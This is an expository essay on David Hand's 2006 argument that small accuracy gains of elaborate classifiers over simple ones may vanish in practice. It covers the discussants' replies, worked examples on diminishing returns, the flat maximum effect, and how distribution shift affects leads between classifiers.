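# Hand's argument that small gains in classifier accuracy may vanish in practice

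## Hand's argument and the assumptions it questions

Supervised classification is the task of building a rule, called a classifier, that uses measurements to assign each case to one of several fixed classes. Banks use classifiers to identify loan applicants who are likely to default, and hospitals use them to flag patients who probably have a disease. Researchers have invented many ways to build classifiers, from weighted sums of the measurements to neural networks, and they usually promote a new method by showing that it makes fewer mistakes than older methods on the same data. The statistician David Hand (2006) argued in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* that such comparisons overstate progress. In his view, the newer methods win by small margins under conditions that real applications often don't meet, so much of their measured advantage may disappear in practice.

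Hand was a professor at Imperial College London who had worked for years on consumer lending, the source of many of his examples. His homepage, *Professor David J. Hand OBE FBA MMC*, lists two terms as president of the Royal Statistical Society and a 2012 award for contributions to the credit industry. Early in developing the argument, at a Hamburg workshop in February 2004, he asked why decades of new algorithms had barely displaced logistic regression, an old and fairly simple method, from bank lending. He concluded in *Academic enthusiasms and practical realities in classification problems* (Hand, 2004) that lenders were right to keep it. The same year, he presented an early version of the 2006 paper in Chicago, at the conference of the International Federation of Classification Societies. In *Supervised classification and tunnel vision*, Hand (2005) made the related complaint that researchers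 had focused on one measure of performance and neglected larger influences on it.

*Statistical Science* published the full paper in February 2006, together with four comments and Hand's *Rejoinder* (2006). In *Comment* (2006), Jerome Friedman, a Stanford statistician whose work includes gradient boosting (a way of combining many small decision trees), accepted most of Hand's premises but rejected his conclusion. Ross Gayler (2006), writing in *Comment* as a credit-scoring practitioner at Baycorp Advantage in Melbourne, sided with Hand. Robert Holte (2006), a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, also sided with Hand in *Elaboration on Two Points*, with one reservation. Holte had attracted attention in 1993 by showing that rules using a single measurement came close to full decision trees on many standard data sets. In *Comment* (2006), Robert Stine, a statistician at the Wharton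 School, sympathized with Hand but wanted to see real cases in which complex models had failed.

### A bank and its applicants

A lender loses money when a borrower defaults, so it wants to decline applicants who would default. According to Gayler, the lender has only the data available at the time of application: the form, a credit bureau's file, and its own records if the applicant is already a customer. To build a classifier, the lender gathers data on past borrowers whose loans have ended. Each borrower has a set of measurements, x, such as income and missed payments, and a known class, y, which is either "repaid" or "defaulted". These cases are the training data, which Hand calls the design set. The method is called "supervised" because the classifier is built from cases whose classes are known.

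The usual measure of success is the error rate, the share of cases that the classifier assigns to the wrong class. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) defines it over a whole population of N cases. For a classifier f,

error rate = (number of cases for which f(x) ≠ y) / N.

An error rate means little without a reference point, such as the error rate of the default rule, which assigns every case to the most common class. Hand examined the records of 92,258 borrowers from a major UK bank, of whom 8.86% turned out bad, so predicting that everyone would repay would have given the same error rate. A classifier with an error rate of 8% on those borrowers would sound accurate but would improve on the default rule by less than one percentage point.

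The other reference point is the Bayes error, the lowest error rate that any classifier could reach with the given measurements. Suppose that 30% of the applicants with a certain combination of answers go on to default. The best guess for each of them is "will repay", which is wrong 30% of the time whatever algorithm is used. In general, if p(x) is the probability that an applicant with measurements x defaults, the best guess at x is wrong with probability min(p(x), 1 − p(x)), and the Bayes error is the average of this probability over all applicants. The Bayes error is high in lending. Gayler points out that the measurements do not cause default, which also depends on later events such as a recession or how the lender handles the account.

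Between these limits, the bank can choose among methods of very different complexity. Hand's standard example of a simple classifier is linear discriminant analysis, which Ronald Fisher published in 1936. It computes a weighted sum of the measurements and predicts default when the sum falls on one side of a threshold. A decision tree applies a sequence of tests, such as whether the applicant has missed a payment in the past year and, if so, whether the existing debt is above some amount. A tree can therefore take debt into account only for people who have missed payments, which a plain weighted sum cannot do. Trees with many tests count among the elaborate classifiers, as do neural networks.

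This flexibility can lead to overfitting, in which a classifier fits its particular sample too closely instead of the population behind it. With enough questions, a tree can isolate every borrower in the training data and classify all of them correctly, even those whose outcomes were due to chance, and then do badly on new borrowers. Researchers guard against this by holding back some cases as test data, which they don't use to build the classifier, and measuring the error rate on those cases. The better of two classifiers' lead is the difference between their error rates on the same cases, in percentage points.

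### What the standard comparison takes for granted

The method for comparing classifiers has hardly changed since Hand wrote. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes it as splitting the data into a training set and a test set, allowing anything on the training set, and ranking models on the test set. This ranking carries over to deployment, where the classifier is used on new cases, only if several assumptions hold.

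The most basic assumption is that future cases come from the same distribution as the training data. A random split makes the test cases resemble the training cases, but it can't ensure that next year's applicants will. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) therefore strictly separates testing from deployment and gives each its own data set. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the same-distribution assumption as a contract that deployment often breaks. In lending, the assumption is almost certain to fail, because a lender learns the outcome of a loan months or years after granting it. Liashkov, Varshavskiy and colleagues (2026) built a test around that delay in *PaMIR*, a collection of 19 public credit-default data sets. In their test, the classifier may learn only from loans whose outcomes would already be known. They cite Hand's argument as their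 reason for prioritizing test design over model rankings.

The comparison also assumes that the recorded classes are correct. Gayler doubts lenders' records in general, since lenders build their computer systems to process loans and think about statistical quality afterwards, if at all. The comparison further assumes that the definitions of the classes stay fixed. "Default" commonly means falling three months behind with repayments, but four months would be equally reasonable, and a bank might switch to it if economic conditions changed.

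Finally, a comparison by error rate treats all mistakes as equally costly. A lender can lose most of a loan when a borrower defaults, but loses the profit on a loan when it turns away a good customer, and there is no reason to assume the two amounts are equal. Hand reports that most of the comparative studies he reviewed with Adrien Jamain assumed equal costs.

### The argument, premise by premise

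Hand presents the case in four steps, which amount to the following premises and conclusion.

1. Elaborate classifiers improve on simple ones by small margins, because the first, crude model captures most of what can be predicted.
2. In many and perhaps most applications, the training data do not come from the same distribution as the cases the classifier will meet in use.
3. The labels, the class definitions and the criteria by which people fit and judge classifiers are often uncertain, or wrong for the application.
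4. Published comparisons are unreliable, because their results depend on the choice of data sets, the performance measure and the researcher's skill with each method.

Hand concludes that an elaborate classifier's small measured lead over a simple one may disappear in practice, where the simple one will often do as well or better.

Hand bases the claim about small margins mainly on published results for ten data sets, on which linear discriminant analysis achieved about 85% or more of the best known improvement over the default rule. The best methods' lead is therefore small enough that differences between test conditions and actual use might erase it. Hand also criticizes published comparisons, arguing that part of the lead may not have been real in the first place. Holte summarizes the argument as two claims, that the gains are small and that unpredictable conditions outweigh them.

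Friedman agreed that later improvements are smaller than earlier ones, that the evidence for new methods is often suspect and that important problems remain unsolved, but he did not think it followed that there had been a lack of progress. The argument does have a gap, because a large change in conditions does not necessarily remove a small lead. Suppose a linear rule misclassifies 10% of the test cases and a tree 9%. A recession arrives, and each classifier now gets a further 3% of cases wrong. The error rates rise to 13% and 12%, so the tree still leads by one percentage point, even though the rise was three times as large as its lead. For the lead to vanish, the tree's error rate has to rise by more than the linear rule's, for example from 9% to 12% while the linear rule's goes from 10% to 12%.

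Another of Hand's premises, which is not among the four steps, closes the gap. In discussing unrepresentative training data, Hand writes that the coarse features of a distribution, which simple methods capture, are "more likely to persist than the smaller features" on which elaborate methods depend. If so, changes in the distribution most affect the part of the elaborate classifier's performance that produced its lead.

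How much the argument needs this premise depends on how one reads its conclusion. To doubt that the tree will stay one point ahead, one need only accept that change may affect the two classifiers unequally, in a direction nobody can foresee. To expect the lead to shrink, one must assume that change will hurt the tree more. Hand's paper makes both claims, and the stronger one depends on the unnumbered premise. According to Gayler, credit scorers tend to hold a belief consistent with this premise, that the effect of a single measurement is more stable over time than the effect of a combination. Friedman replied that, without knowledge of how the population will change, there is no reason to expect one method to withstand the change better than another.

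### Problem uncertainty

Hand calls what these mismatches have in common "problem uncertainty". The training data define a problem: a population of cases, a definition of the classes and a judgment about which mistakes matter. The user of the classifier may face a somewhat different problem. Hand describes the problem in the data as "merely a single such problem drawn from a notional distribution of problems".

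Hand calls problem uncertainty a relative of overfitting, but the two can occur separately. Overfitting is a gap between the sample and the population that produced it. More data from that population narrow the gap, and a test set drawn from it reveals the gap. Problem uncertainty concerns the difference between that population, with its classes and costs, and the problem the classifier will have to solve. A bank could have a tree that describes ten million past loans perfectly, without overfitting, and still face problem uncertainty. An ordinary test set would not reveal this, because it comes from the old problem too. Hand also remarks that if the distributions are the wrong ones, it does not matter how statistically significant an improvement is.

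Hand's first illustration is the cost of mistakes, shown here with invented figures. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 applicants would default. The linear rule accepts 60 of the defaulters and turns away 40 good customers, which makes 100 errors, or 10%. The tree accepts 75 defaulters and turns away 15 good customers, which makes 90 errors, or 9%. But if accepting a defaulter costs the bank ten times as much as refusing a good customer, the linear rule costs 640 units and the tree 765. The tree has the lower error rate but the higher cost because error rate counts both kinds of mistake equally. The tree is cheaper only if accepting a defaulter costs less than about 1.7 times as much as refusing a good customer.

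Friedman thought the distinction between overfitting and a change in the problem was less deep than it looks, because the remedy for both is to fit the training data less closely. That seems right, but it leaves open how much less closely to fit. For overfitting, testing on held-back data gives an answer. Friedman concedes that when the problem itself may change, this technique is too optimistic and leads people to fit too closely.

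### What Hand does not claim

The paper's title suggests a stronger claim than Hand makes in the text. Stine read the paper as claiming that nearly everything since Fisher's linear method offers little benefit in practice. Hand writes that "much of the purported advance may well be illusory", but in the same passage he calls it absurd to suggest that no major advances will ever come, and cites the bootstrap (a technique for judging uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data) as a past example. Friedman had named support vector machines and methods that combine many classifiers as major advances. In the rejoinder, Hand agreed that these were "significant theoretical and practical advances" and said his point was "milder", that people had inflated their practical impact.

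Hand does not claim that simple classifiers always perform better. He notes that if the definition of a class changes after a bank has built its classifier, whether the simpler model does better depends on how the definition changes. He also accepts that a small gain in accuracy can be worth having, for instance in medical screening, where it may mean diagnosing people in time to treat them. And he allows that his argument may be weaker in science and engineering, the fields Friedman works in, than in lending and fraud detection, where populations change faster.

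Hand prefers simple models only when analysts do not know enough about how the real problem will differ from the recorded one, which he suspects is very often the case. When they do know enough, he thinks they can build a more sophisticated model that allows for the difference. This is also his answer to Stine's request for examples of complex models failing. Had he shown a linear rule beating a complex one on a drifting population, critics could have responded with a more elaborate model designed for drift, which would have won. The answer is fair, but it makes his claim hard to test on any single data set, because the claim concerns what happens across many applications when people use standard tools without knowing what will change.

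Hand's advice to researchers follows from the same view. Adding a unit to a neural network may cut the error rate by 0.5% on the distribution the data came from, but he says it is often more useful to find out that the data do not represent the new cases or that error rate was the wrong thing to measure.

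## Why each refinement of a classifier tends to gain less

Hand's claim that elaborate classifiers outperform simple ones only by small margins starts from how people build statistical models. They usually capture the largest features of the data first and then the smaller ones, so the first crude model makes the biggest gain and each refinement has less error left to remove. Hand adds that the field itself developed in this order, from linear rules to neural networks and support vector machines (which place the boundary between two classes as far as possible from the nearest cases in each). The newer methods could therefore reduce only the error that the older ones left.

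### Measurements that repeat one another

Hand illustrates the point with regression, which predicts a number instead of a class, because the mathematics is simpler. Suppose an analyst predicts an outcome y from d measurements, and scales all the variables, including y, to have variance 1. Every pair of measurements has correlation ρ, and each measurement has correlation τ with y.

The measurements are interchangeable, so the best linear prediction weights them equally and is a multiple of their sum, S. The variance of S is d + d(d − 1)ρ, because each measurement contributes 1 and each of the d(d − 1) ordered pairs contributes ρ. The covariance of S with y is dτ. The share of the outcome's variance that S explains is the squared correlation between the two:

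explained share = (dτ)² / [d + d(d − 1)ρ] = dτ² / [1 + (d − 1)ρ].

The unexplained variance is V(d) = 1 − dτ² / [1 + (d − 1)ρ]. One more measurement reduces it by

V(d) − V(d + 1) = τ²(1 − ρ) / {[1 + (d − 1)ρ] [1 + dρ]}.

If the measurements are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), each one adds τ² to the variance explained. If ρ is positive, the denominator grows with d and the gains shrink. With τ = ρ = 0.5, the first measurement explains 0.250 of the variance and the next three add 0.083, 0.042 and 0.025. The fourth measurement predicts as well as the first when used alone, but it mostly repeats information already in the other three. Similarly, a bank learns less from an applicant's savings if it already knows the applicant's income.

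Hand plots V(d) for τ = 0.5 and mistakenly remarks that at ρ = 0.9 the first measurement explains almost all of the variance in the outcome. A measurement with correlation 0.5 explains 25% of the variance, whatever ρ is. As d grows, the explained share approaches τ²/ρ, which is 27.8% here, so the first measurement supplies 90% of what such measurements can ever explain. The gains shrink as steeply as Hand thought, but more than 70% of the variance remains unexplained however many of these measurements the analyst collects.

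By the same formula, a new measurement can add much more if it is uncorrelated with the existing ones. With τ = ρ = 0.5, a fifth measurement of the same kind adds less than 0.02, while one equally correlated with the outcome but uncorrelated with the other four adds 0.25. In the rejoinder, Hand says that well-chosen new variables are likely to improve a classifier more than "juggling with classification rules".

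Friedman objected that the example is about adding measurements, and that redundant measurements help old and new methods equally little. He is right, so the example is only an analogy. It supports Hand only if, for example, a further split in a tree also tends to repeat what earlier splits have captured. Hand replied that he had meant it only as a further illustration of how modelling proceeds.

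Stine made a more damaging objection. Made-up examples can support any conclusion, he argued, and he constructed one in which the gains grow. Let Y be the outcome and ε₁, ε₂ and ε₃ be independent noise terms, all with variance 1. The four measurements are

X₁ = τY + ε₁ + ε₂
X₂ = τY + ε₁ − ε₂
X₃ = τY − ε₁ + ε₃
X₄ = τY − ε₁ − ε₃.

τ is the covariance of each measurement with Y, though Stine calls it the correlation. The correlation is τ/√(τ² + 2), or about 0.17 when τ = 0.25. With that value of τ, an analyst who adds the most helpful measurement at each step explains 3% of the variance with one measurement, 11% with two, 24% with three and 100% with four. The last step gains so much because the noise cancels when all four measurements are added, leaving exactly 4τY.

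The measurements in Hand's example repeat each other, while Stine's X₁ and X₃ contain the same noise with opposite signs, which makes them negatively correlated, so each corrects the other. Hand's own formula gives growing gains when ρ is negative. With ρ = −0.2 and τ = 0.25, four successive measurements add 0.06, 0.09, 0.16 and 0.31. Hand assumed that ρ was not negative and remarked that this merely avoided some detail, but the shrinking gains depend on that assumption.

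How often real measurements correct each other is an empirical question. Hand replied that the evidence shows shrinking gains are the norm, and Stine said his own experience with real data was similar. But Stine worried about how anyone would discover the exceptions. Methods that add one measurement at a time are poor at finding these exceptions, and an analyst with few cases and 1,000 measurements would have no reason to try the sum of them all. He gave the example of a regression model from his work with Dean Foster on predicting bankruptcy. It did as well as elaborate trees, but it included interactions, which are terms for combinations of measurements, and its predictions were much worse without them.

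### The room left for improvement

In classification, Hand argues, the error rate can't fall below the Bayes error, which limits how much later refinements can gain. Let m₀ be the error rate of the default rule, which with two classes is the share of the smaller class. Let m₁ be the error rate of the first simple classifier and m_b the Bayes error. The first classifier removes m₀ − m₁, and all later refinements together can remove at most m₁ − m_b. Suppose 30% of a bank's applicants would default, a simple rule misclassifies 16% and the Bayes error is 12%. The simple rule removes 14 percentage points of error, and all later refinements together can remove at most four more.

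The first step gains more than all later steps combined if it covers more than half the distance from the default rule to the Bayes error, but it may cover less. If the first rule lowered the error rate only from 30% to 28%, 16 points of possible improvement would remain, and the second rule might gain ten of them. The bound shows that the room for improvement shrinks with each gain, but the size of the first gain depends on the data.

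Hand expects the first step to be large because, in real problems with two classes, the average measurements usually differ between the classes. Defaulters, for instance, might have lower incomes and more missed payments on average than other borrowers. A straight boundary between the two averages then achieves much of the possible separation. Researchers can construct data that no straight boundary separates well, such as two intertwined spirals or a checkerboard, but Hand considers such patterns exceedingly rare in practice. He conjectures that they are rare because people collect measurements that they expect to differ between the classes. He writes that it would be "an extraordinary intellectual feat" to foresee that two classes would separate only through some intricate combination of measurements.

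Gayler gives two further reasons. A combination of measurements could predict default while no single one does only if their separate effects cancelled exactly, which is improbable. Lenders also have to justify each measurement they use, operationally and legally, and that is easier when the measurement predicts default by itself.

### Ten data sets

Hand's main evidence comes from a collection of published results that he assembled with Adrien Jamain. The journal article on that project, *Mining Supervised Classification Performance Studies*, describes a data set of 5,807 results. Hand selected ten data sets at random and compared linear discriminant analysis with the lowest error rate he could find in the literature. He then calculated how much of the best method's improvement over the default rule the linear method had achieved:

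share = (default error − linear error) / (default error − best error).

On the segmentation data, the default rule misclassifies 76% of cases, linear discriminant analysis 8.3% and the best method 1.4%. Compared with the default rule, the linear method cuts the error rate by 67.7 percentage points and the best method by 74.6, so the linear method achieves 91% of the best method's reduction. The last column below, which Hand did not include, divides the linear method's error rate by the best method's.

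| Data set | Best error (%) | Linear error (%) | Default error (%) | Share of gain (%) | Linear ÷ best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | 1.4 | 8.3 | 76.0 | 91 | 5.9 |
| Pima | 19.8 | 22.1 | 35.0 | 85 | 1.1 |
| House votes | 2.7 | 4.6 | 38.6 | 95 | 1.7 |
| Vehicle | 14.5 | 21.6 | 75.0 | 88 | 1.5 |
| Satimage | 8.5 | 16.0 | 75.8 | 89 | 1.9 |
| Heart Cleveland | 14.1 | 14.1 | 56.0 | 100 | 1.0 |
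| Splice | 3.3 | 5.7 | 47.5 | 95 | 1.7 |
| Waveform | 0.35 | 0.4 | 66.7 | 99.9 | 1.1 |
| Led7 | 26.5 | 26.5 | 90.0 | 100 | 1.0 |
| Breast Wisconsin | 2.6 | 3.8 | 34.5 | 96 | 1.5 |

The waveform figures cannot be right. This is an artificial three-class problem, generated by adding random noise to mixtures of triangular waves, so the generating process determines its Bayes error. *Support Vector Machines with Applications* gives that error as 14%, so no classifier can have a true error rate of 0.35% on this problem. The same article reports 14.67% for a support vector machine and cites 19.1% for Fisher's linear method. With those figures, which come from separate experiments, the linear method's share is about 91% instead of 99.9%. The row would still support Hand's argument, but the best method's lead would be more than four percentage points instead of 0.05.

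The shares also depend heavily on the default rule. Its error rate exceeds 50% on six of the ten data sets, which is possible only with more than two classes and makes the rule very easy to beat. On Satimage, the linear method misclassifies 16% of cases and the best method 8.5%, yet the share is 89% because the default rule is wrong three times out of four.

Selection bias works in the other direction, making the linear method look worse than it is. The "best" result is the lowest error rate among many that researchers have published on the same data, and some of those will be low by luck. Friedman acknowledged this bias and said its size was unknown.

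Friedman nevertheless read the table as evidence against Hand. On six of the ten data sets, linear discriminant analysis makes at least 45% more errors than the best method, and on the segmentation data it makes nearly six times as many. Hand had already mentioned the sixfold ratio, which Willi Sauerbrei had pointed out to him, and had answered that large ratios between small error rates affect only a small proportion of cases. Friedman called this "true but not relevant". If one classifier of handwritten zip codes makes twice as many errors as another, the post office pays twice as much to handle misdirected mail. He said he had never seen a problem in which costs were proportional to Hand's share. Stine added that the reduction in error rate from 8.3% to 1.4% might be worth a great deal of money, but that nobody could tell without knowing the application.

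Hand replied that both readings were correct and suited different purposes. He accepted the zip code example, since he imagined that handwriting changes little over time. In other problems, he would put little trust in a tenfold reduction from 0.001 to 0.0001, because a slight shift in the distributions could make the difference irrelevant.

Friedman has the stronger argument about costs. A lender that already uses a linear rule does not need to know how much worse the default rule would be. Its saving from a better classifier depends on how many errors the change removes and what each one costs. But Hand's larger argument depends on the lead being small compared with the effects of changed conditions, not on the share. In the table, the lead is about seven percentage points on three data sets and less than 2.5 on the other seven, though the waveform figure is unreliable. Whether changed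 conditions could cancel leads of that size is a separate question.

Some complex classifiers had larger leads over simple ones at the time, especially in image recognition. *Support Vector Machines with Applications* cites an experiment on identifying the gender of 1,755 faces, in which a support vector machine misclassified 3.2% and Fisher's linear method 12.9%. By Hand's measure, the linear method achieved about 74% of the available gain, a smaller share than it achieved on any of his ten data sets.

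### Adding complexity one step at a time

Hand fitted a sequence of models to see how gains accumulate between a simple classifier and a complex one, which comparing only the two finished classifiers would not show. He used a public data set of 208 sonar readings, 111 from metal objects and 97 from rocks, each with 60 measurements. He randomly split the data in half for training and testing, then trained neural networks with increasing numbers of hidden nodes. A hidden node computes a weighted sum of the measurements and passes it through a curve. A network with one hidden node can separate the classes only with a straight boundary, and each additional node lets the boundary bend more. Hand trained 100 networks of each size, then repeated the exercise with trees that had increasing numbers of end points.

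For both methods, the step from the default rule to the first real model reduced the error rate far more than any later step. The test set had only about 104 sonar readings, so one percentage point corresponds to a single reading. That is enough data to show that the first step is large, but not to measure the later steps precisely.

Holte tested single-measurement rules on more data sets in 1993 and found that on most of them the rules were about three percentage points less accurate than the trees of C4.5, a leading tree-building program. In a later study, Holte, Peter Auer and Wolfgang Maass found that trees with two levels of questions closed much of that gap and beat C4.5 on four of 15 data sets.

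For his comment on Hand, Holte tabulated the accuracy of trees with zero, one and two levels on those 15 data sets. A tree with no levels is the default rule. He estimated accuracy by cross-validation: he split each data set into 25 parts, built a tree from 24 of them, tested it on the remaining part, and averaged the results after each part had been used once for testing. On average, the first level added 16.6 percentage points of accuracy and the second added 5.4.

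Results on individual data sets vary considerably around the averages. On nine data sets, the first level adds more accuracy than the second, as Hand would predict. On two, neither level improves on the default rule. On the remaining four, which Holte labels AP, LA, SP and CH, the second level adds more than the first. On CH, accuracy rises from 52.2% to 66.1% with the first level and to 86.9% with the second. On AP, accuracy falls from 80.2% to 80.0% with the first level, then rises to 88.6% with the second. Someone who stopped because the first level had not helped would have missed the whole improvement, which is the danger Stine described.

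These exceptions count against the idea that the first step always gains the most. They weaken Hand's conclusion about simple classifiers less, because a tree with two levels is still simple. Based on his results, Holte proposed a "simplicity-first methodology", in which one begins with the simplest classifier and moves to more complex ones only if it proves unacceptable. Nobody can tell in advance how much of a data set's structure a very simple rule will capture.

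### The flat maximum effect

Even among linear rules, using the best possible weights for the measurements often improves predictions only slightly over weighting them equally. Researchers call this the flat maximum effect, because a graph of performance against the weights would have a broad, nearly level top.

Hand sketches a proof that different weights can produce similar scores. Scale the measurements x₁, …, x_d to have mean 0 and variance 1, and let r_ij be the correlation between x_i and x_j. Let v be their plain average, and let w be any weighted average whose weights w_j are non-negative and add up to 1. Then

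cov(v, w) = Σ_j w_j R_j, where R_j = (1/d) Σ_i r_ij.

Here R_j is the average correlation of measurement j with all the measurements, including itself. A weighted average of the R_j cannot be smaller than the smallest of them, so cov(v, w) ≥ min R_j. To get the correlation, one divides the covariance by the standard deviations of v and w. Neither can exceed 1, because averaging variables with variance 1 never produces a larger variance. Dividing a positive number by something no greater than 1 cannot reduce it. Therefore, if min R_j is positive,

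corr(v, w) ≥ min R_j.

If four measurements all have correlation 0.6 with one another, each R_j is (1 + 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.6)/4 = 0.70, so any score with non-negative weights has a correlation of at least 0.70 with the plain average. The actual minimum is about 0.84, which occurs when all the weight is on one measurement. The covariance is then 0.70 and the plain average has standard deviation √0.70 ≈ 0.84, so the correlation is 0.70/0.84 ≈ 0.84. With weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the correlation is 0.99. If all four measurements predict the outcome equally well, these uneven weights still explain 97% as much of its variance as equal weights, which are the best choice in that case.

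The result requires that the analyst know whether each measurement rises or falls with the outcome, since the weights cannot be negative, and that the measurements be substantially correlated. If the four measurements were uncorrelated, the bound would fall to 0.25 and the correlation with a single measurement to 0.50. The proof also applies to scores, not decisions, so two highly correlated scores can still lead to different decisions about an applicant near the threshold.

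Friedman gave another reason why quite different models have similar error rates. To make the fewest errors, a classifier only has to identify the most probable class for each case, even if its probability estimates are far off. Suppose an applicant has a 40% chance of defaulting. A crude model that estimates 10% and a refined model that estimates 39% both predict repayment, so they make the same number of errors on such applicants. The refined model is much more useful to a bank that sets interest rates by risk. Friedman argued that flexible modern methods could be distinctly better when people need probabilities or a ranking of cases by risk, even where their error rates are similar to those of other methods.

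Hand admitted that he had criticized error rate and then used it in his own examples. He had wanted results from experts in each method, so that nobody could blame his inexperience if the elaborate methods did poorly, and most of those experts had reported error rates. He believed that his conclusions would also hold for other measures, but his table cannot show whether they do.

Gayler calls the flat maximum "a great advantage" in credit scoring. If many models fit the data about equally well, the modeller can choose among them on other grounds, such as how well they will hold up as the population changes or how finely they let the lender control the share of applications it declines. Credit scorers value this freedom enough to prefer measurements that make a flat maximum more likely, which are those where the risk of default consistently rises or consistently falls as the measurement increases.

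Gayler also thinks the modeller's skill narrows the gap between methods. Unlike a tree, regression does not find combinations of measurements by itself, but a skilled analyst can add the important ones by hand. The high Bayes error in lending then makes any remaining difference hard to detect.

### Equal scores and unequal behaviour

The choice among equally good models can still matter, because models that score the same on test data can behave differently elsewhere. For example, while the four measurements above have a correlation of 0.6 with one another, a score based on one of them has a correlation of 0.84 with the average of all four. If the measurements became uncorrelated in deployment, that figure would fall to 0.50. The two scores would then often disagree about the same applicant, and test data from the earlier population would not have shown which one to prefer.

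Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google named this problem "underspecification" in a 2020 paper. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on held-back data from the same source. In one experiment, they trained image classifiers that differed only in the random numbers used during training. The classifiers' accuracy was nearly the same on the standard test images but varied much more on images altered in ways the training data did not include. The group found similar problems in medical imaging, language processing and predicting disease from health records.

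This finding supports Hand's warning that a small lead on test data is a poor guide to performance in deployment, since even classifiers with no measurable difference on test data can perform differently once deployed. But it gives no general reason to expect the simpler of two classifiers to do better, and linear rules with different weights can also differ in deployment.

*Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) warns that the same modelling procedure can give substantially different predictions for the same patient, even when it is applied to samples of the same size from one population. The problem is worst with small samples, and it affects simple methods too. The paper cites a 2023 review in which 73% of clinical models based on logistic regression had fewer cases than the recommended minimum.

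### Later comparisons

The Fragile Families Challenge of 2017 was an unusually strict test of the value of elaborate models. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes how 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes for families with a 15-year-old child, including the child's school grades, eviction and material hardship. The teams had 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, collected between the child's birth and the age of nine, and they knew the later outcomes for half of the families. The organizers withheld the other outcomes for evaluation, so no team could tune its model to the final test.

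They scored the predictions by

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared errors from predicting the training average for everyone).

A score of 1 is perfect, and a score of 0 is no better than predicting the average. The best scores were about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. The organizers had also fitted a benchmark model, a linear or logistic regression with only four predictors: the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the child's birth, and an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it. The best submissions were only slightly better than this benchmark, and many were worse.

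The models also made very similar predictions. For every outcome, the two most different submissions were closer to each other than the best submission was to the truth. The size of the error depended mainly on which family the teams were predicting and only weakly on the technique, and combining the submissions did not substantially improve the predictions. This resembles the flat maximum, but the methods were far more varied than weighted sums.

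The margins were so small that which model won was partly a matter of luck. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) report that repeatedly resampling the evaluation data and ranking the models again changes the top-ranked model in more than half of the resamples for grades, and in nearly a quarter for grit, a measure of the child's perseverance.

Freiesleben and Zezulka caution against concluding that life outcomes are inherently unpredictable. The challenge had about three times as many variables as families, so the elaborate methods may have had too little data to perform at their best. They cite later work in which a transformer (the type of neural network behind most language models) used extensive Danish labour and health records to predict individual mortality better than simple baselines. Its accuracy was still only about 78%.

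Missing measurements may also have limited the models' accuracy. In a follow-up study, researchers interviewed 40 of the children and their families, focusing on teenagers whose grades the models had predicted badly. One girl had done better than predicted thanks to strong support from people outside her immediate family, which the survey had not recorded. No refinement of the classifier could have supplied that information. This fits Hand's view that new variables often help more than new methods.

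Medicine offers the largest body of direct comparisons. Hu and colleagues discuss a 2019 review that compared logistic regression with machine learning on clinical tables, in which each row is a patient and each column a measurement. The review found no benefit from machine learning in the 145 comparisons with a low risk of bias. It measured performance by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition receives a higher score than one without it. Because this area measures ranking, the result counts against Friedman's suggestion that flexible methods would rank cases better even where error rates were similar.

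This evidence largely does not test the other half of Friedman's suggestion, about the probabilities themselves. In the review, 56 of the 71 studies did not report calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies.

The review's categories do not quite match simple and elaborate classifiers either. It counted logistic regression as machine learning if the researchers had used the data to determine its settings or choose its predictors, and the other category included only models that experts had specified in advance. Some comparisons may therefore have been between two forms of logistic regression.

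Hu and colleagues think the choice between logistic regression and machine learning depends on the data. Logistic regression tends to be the better choice for clinical tables because they usually have modest numbers of patients, noisy records, few predictors and roughly linear relationships. They accept that machine learning is clearly superior on medical images and text, and they expect it to do better on tables with many predictors and complex interactions. Machine learning also needs more data. In one study they cite, random forests, which average the predictions of many trees, needed more than 20 times as many patients with the outcome per predictor as logistic regression to perform stably. A tie on a small clinical data set may therefore mean only that the more elaborate method had too few patients to learn from.

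## When changed conditions cancel a lead

Hand writes that small gains "may well be swamped" by mismatches between the problem in the data and the real one. But as the recession example showed, two classifiers can both become much less accurate while the difference between them stays the same, because one's lead over the other depends only on the cases where they give different answers.

### Where two classifiers disagree

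Suppose classifiers A and B each assign cases to one of two classes. Let D be the set of cases on which they disagree, P(D) its share of all cases, and q the share of D that A classifies correctly. On each case in D exactly one of them is right, so B is right on the remaining 1 − q. Outside D, they are right or wrong together. A's lead is therefore

lead = P(D)q − P(D)(1 − q) = P(D)(2q − 1).

Suppose classifiers A and B disagree on 600 of 10,000 test cases, and A is right on 340 of the 600. Then the disagreement rate, P(D), is 6%, the share of disagreements that A gets right, q, is 56.7%, and A leads by 80 cases, or 0.8 percentage points. If q falls to 50% in deployment, the lead disappears. If it falls to 45%, A is right on 270 of the 600 disagreements and B on 330, so A trails by 0.6 points.

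Changes outside D have no such effect. If both classifiers misclassify 1,000 more of the other 9,400 cases, both error rates rise by ten percentage points and A is still 0.8 points ahead.

Equal leads can also differ in how easily they disappear. A would have the same lead if it disagreed with B on only 80 cases and was right on all of them, or on 4,000 and was right on 2,040. To erase the lead, q would have to fall from 100% to 50% with 80 disagreements, but only from 51% to 50% with 4,000.

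When there are more than two classes, two classifiers can give different wrong answers, and A's lead over B is the share of cases that only A gets right minus the share that only B gets right. In *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, Mania and Sra (2020) constructed an example in which three models have accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%, and each gets right everything that the weaker ones do. In the new population, the cases that only the best model gets right no longer occur, so its ten-point lead over the middle model vanishes, although it still gets right everything that the middle model does.

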